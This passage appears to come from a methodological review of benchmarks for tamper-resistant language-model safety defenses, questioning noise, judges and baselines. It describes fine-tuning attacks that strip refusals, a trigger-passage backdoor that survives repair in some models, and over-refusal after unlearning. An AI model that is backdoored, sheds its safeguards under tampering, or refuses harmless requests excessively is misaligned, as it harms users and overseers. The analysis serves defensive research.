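| Booster | Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Simplified TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

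(The paper's wording implies, without quite stating, that the higher scores belong to the undefended models.)

The two Booster rows are the clearest evidence in any of the suites that a gain depends on the model. Both undefended models scored 0.56, so a floor effect cannot explain why the gain was three times as large on Qwen. Poor settings are also an unlikely explanation, since the team tuned the settings on each model separately. If the test used all 313 StrongREJECT prompts, sampling error does not explain the difference either, because the two gains differ by 0.34 with a 95% interval of at most ±0.10.

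The experiment apparently includes only one final defended model per row, so training luck could explain the difference if the standard deviation of scores between runs were about 0.09 or more. That would be a lot for an ordinary model, but RepNoise varied by much more than that between seeds. The difference could also come from earlier safety training instead of the model family, because Qwen3-8B had been through post-training and Llama-3-8B had not.

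Every version of both defenses, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack. The team had tuned the defenses only against the weak attack, so this result does not prove that tuning is useless against strong ones. A search that used the strong attack might have found different settings.

The default settings did put the defenses at a disadvantage on general ability, since the tuned versions lost less of it in five of six cases. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, Booster lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 points with the default settings and by 8 points with the tuned ones. The team had also departed from the published settings where these clearly did not work. They trained SDD with a learning rate 40 times as high as the original, which gave little protection, and cut CTRL's training from 50 passes over the data to 5. These changes are sensible, but the team made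 them by hand for only some of the defenses, so the comparison of the seven was not fully equal.

### What the highest of 40 scores measures

Picking the most harmful of 40 runs favors lucky scores, just as picking a defense's best setting does. Suppose 40 settings are equally harmful and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest score will be about 2.2 standard deviations above the true value, or 0.04 too high. TamperBench's search probably makes such an overestimate more likely, because it concentrates on promising settings, producing many runs with nearly the same true score.

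The model with the highest harmfulness score may owe part of that score to a lucky training run, which an attacker can exploit by keeping the model. It may also score high because the judge made mistakes in its favor or because it happened to do well on these particular prompts, neither of which helps an attacker. Testing the model again on new prompts would remove this second kind of luck, and retraining with the same settings would show how much of the score was due to the first.

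When a defended and an undefended model go through the same search, the upward bias partly cancels in the subtraction. It cancels fully only if their scores vary equally. Suppose an undefended model averages 0.80 over all settings with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a defended one averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 40 independent runs each, the expected highest scores are

0.80 + 2.16 × 0.02 = 0.84

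0.60 + 2.16 × 0.10 = 0.82

In an invented example, a defense lowers the average score by 0.20 but the highest score by only 0.03. Only the drop in the highest score matters against an attacker with 40 attempts.

The ability limit can also bias the comparison. If a model loses its general ability easily, fewer of its runs pass the filter, and the highest of 10 scores is on average only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.2. With a standard deviation of 0.05, this alone would make the model look about 0.03 safer.

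TamperBench also reports the most harmful of 40 runs for harmless fine-tuning, although the typical result matters more there. The average across the two harmless modifications was 0.35 for undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.26 for the released CRL version, so CRL may offer some protection against accidents, although it offered none against attackers. It is unclear how much CRL would help a typical user, because these figures come from the most harmful runs and the harmless data consisted only of text from books. The results therefore provide little evidence about the ordinary uses of fine-tuning, such as instruction-following or math, that most tests of SafeLoRA and replay examine.

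### Gaps of a few hundredths

Most of the gaps between rebuilt defenses and undefended models are 0.06 or less. Hossain and colleagues give no error bars and do not state how many StrongREJECT prompts they used. With the full set of 313, the sampling error of the gap between two scores near 0.85 could be as large as ±0.056. It should be smaller for averages over several modifications, and smaller again in an analysis that compares the models prompt by prompt. A gap of 0.04 may be only sampling error. TAR's gap of 0.06 is more likely to be a real property of the one model the team trained, though another training run of TAR might not have it.

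The choice of judge can change a result just as much. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the released CRL model and the undefended model both averaged 0.85 after malicious modification. With the Gemma judge, CRL scored 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. The released TAR model scored 0.41 with the Gemma judge, an apparent gain of 0.35, but with GPT-4o-mini its highest score was only 0.12 below the undefended model's. Some of TAR's gain came from refusals, since after tampering it still refused 38% of the prompts on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The Gemma judge might also give less credit to the poor answers of a damaged model.

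Other prompt sets could also change the order of the models. Across 48 pairs of model and modification, the team compared the rise in StrongREJECT scores with the rise in other harmfulness scores. The rank correlation was 0.71 for the JailbreakBench prompts but only 0.54 for a test based on Qi and colleagues' 2023 work. Two measures with a correlation of 0.54 will often differ on which of two similar models is safer.

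Neither the main text nor the appendices report a run repeated with another seed. The extra compute is not a convincing reason for leaving repeats out. Searching 40 settings for each combination of 21 models and eight fine-tuning modifications takes 21 × 8 × 40 = 6,720 training runs. Retraining each of the 168 winning settings with four new seeds would have added 672 runs, or 10%. For the rebuilt defenses, training each defense again would be even more useful.

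### TamperTest's single score

A highest score also ignores how long a defense lasts. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, tested models every 100 steps during 500 steps of fine-tuning, so that a defense which fails at step 400 gets more credit than one which fails at step 50. Like the main version of TAR, their suite concerns hazardous biology knowledge and not refusals. It defines a model's safety as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions it gets wrong, and its capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score is

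TRI = (1/T) · ∫₀ᵀ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

where T is the number of fine-tuning steps. (The published formula omits the 1/T, but scores below 1 imply it.) Multiplying the two quantities at each step means that a model cannot earn a high score by being safe at one time and capable at another.

The suite covers 11 models, including three versions of Llama 3 8B defended with TAR, latent adversarial training (LAT) and representation rerouting (RR). LAT trains a model to stay safe despite disturbances to its internal representations, and RR scrambles the representations behind harmful answers. TamperBench tested the same three methods.

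| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, no defense | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no defense | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Dahlgren and Muhamed write that LAT outperformed the undefended baseline, but its lead was only 0.005. Changing the number of examples per training step from eight to four moved the score of undefended Llama 3.1 by 0.022, more than four times that lead. The baseline is also a newer model than the defended ones. Each test had 100 questions, so a typical TRI has a sampling error of roughly ±0.06. The results therefore do not show a gain or a loss for either LAT or RR. This agrees with TamperBench, where both refused about as rarely after tampering as the undefended model.

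TAR's low score is far outside the noise, but its two components are suspicious. Its average safety was 0.917, which means that it answered only about 8% of the biosecurity questions correctly, well below the 25% that guessing would give. The TAR model probably failed to give a valid answer to most questions, as it did for some of those in TamperBench. That would lower its capability score and raise its safety score at the same time, and neither would be a good measure of what the model knows. (The paper's text also gives TAR a TRI of 0.161, not 0.145.)

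TRI does not isolate the effect of a defense. Phi-3-Mini ranked first without a defense, and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334) scored higher than Qwen3 4B (0.284). A model that never learned much biology gets a high safety score from the start, so only a comparison with the same model without the defense can show a gain.

### Tests of the defenses TamperBench leaves out

Two other projects from 2026 cover some of the fine-tuning-stage and post-tuning methods. In their survey of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues tested whether a little extra safety training could repair models that someone had secretly trained to comply whenever a certain passage of text came before a request. An earlier paper, which used only Llama 2 7B, had found that this kind of backdoor survives such repair. Li and colleagues trained each model on 50 refusals and then tested it on 50 harmful requests with the passage in front:

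| Model | Complied before repair | Complied after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, chat version | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen 4B, chat version | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen 4B, base version | 64% | 72% |

The repair nearly eliminated the problem in one model and had no measurable effect on the other two. With 50 prompts, the rises of 6 and 8 points amount to only three and four answers, but the fall of 50 points is much too large to be chance. The two Qwen models come from one family, so knowing the family would not have been enough to predict the result.

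SafeTune covers many more methods. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, collected implementations of SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, AsFT, Lisa and dozens of others, along with a fixed recipe for harmless fine-tuning. Their main measure is the average refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts, which together contain about 4,000 prompts. These are the changes in that rate after fine-tuning without a defense, in percentage points:

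| Model | Refusal rate before | Math | Code | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

Code training removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals but barely affected Qwen's, so a defense could recover up to 64.5 points on the Llama model and almost none on Qwen. Many published tests use only math training, which did little damage to any of the four models here. A defense that looks useless after math training may still be valuable after training on code or general instructions.

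The results for defended models are harder to interpret. Seth and colleagues report that a small group of methods worked fairly consistently across families, while seven others, including TAR, Lisa and AsFT, barely beat undefended fine-tuning and had refusal rates of 22% or less. But in their own results, undefended fine-tuning left a refusal rate above 22% in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The seven methods must therefore have been compared with a different baseline that had a much lower refusal rate. Seth and colleagues mention a separate undefended run for methods of this type but give no figures for it. Their AsFT result also conflicts with the experiments by Entesari and Fazlyab, where AsFT had clear gains on three models with three seeds each. Until the baseline is published, the SafeTune result is weak evidence against these seven methods.

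All of SafeTune's results come from single runs with seed 42, and its developers decline to rank methods that differ by small amounts. They measure safety by the refusal rate on harmful prompts, which also favors overly cautious models. After training on code without a defense, Llama 3.2 3B refused 13.6% of these prompts. NPO, an unlearning method that trains the model away from harmful answers, raised this to 99.1%, compared with 78.1% for the original model. The suite includes 1,320 harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, but the published comparisons omit those results, so it is unclear whether the model treated with NPO still answers reasonable questions.

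One of SafeTune's case studies shows how much a defense's ranking can depend on its settings. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on doctor-patient conversations, which lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 87.0% to 57.5%. They then applied Task Arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from separate safety training to the model. At full strength, it lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and cut accuracy on medical questions from 50.6% to 20.7%. At a fifth of that strength, it raised the refusal rate to 72.0% and kept accuracy at 50.0%. A suite that tested only the full-strength version would have ranked Task Arithmetic below leaving the fine-tuned model unrepaired.
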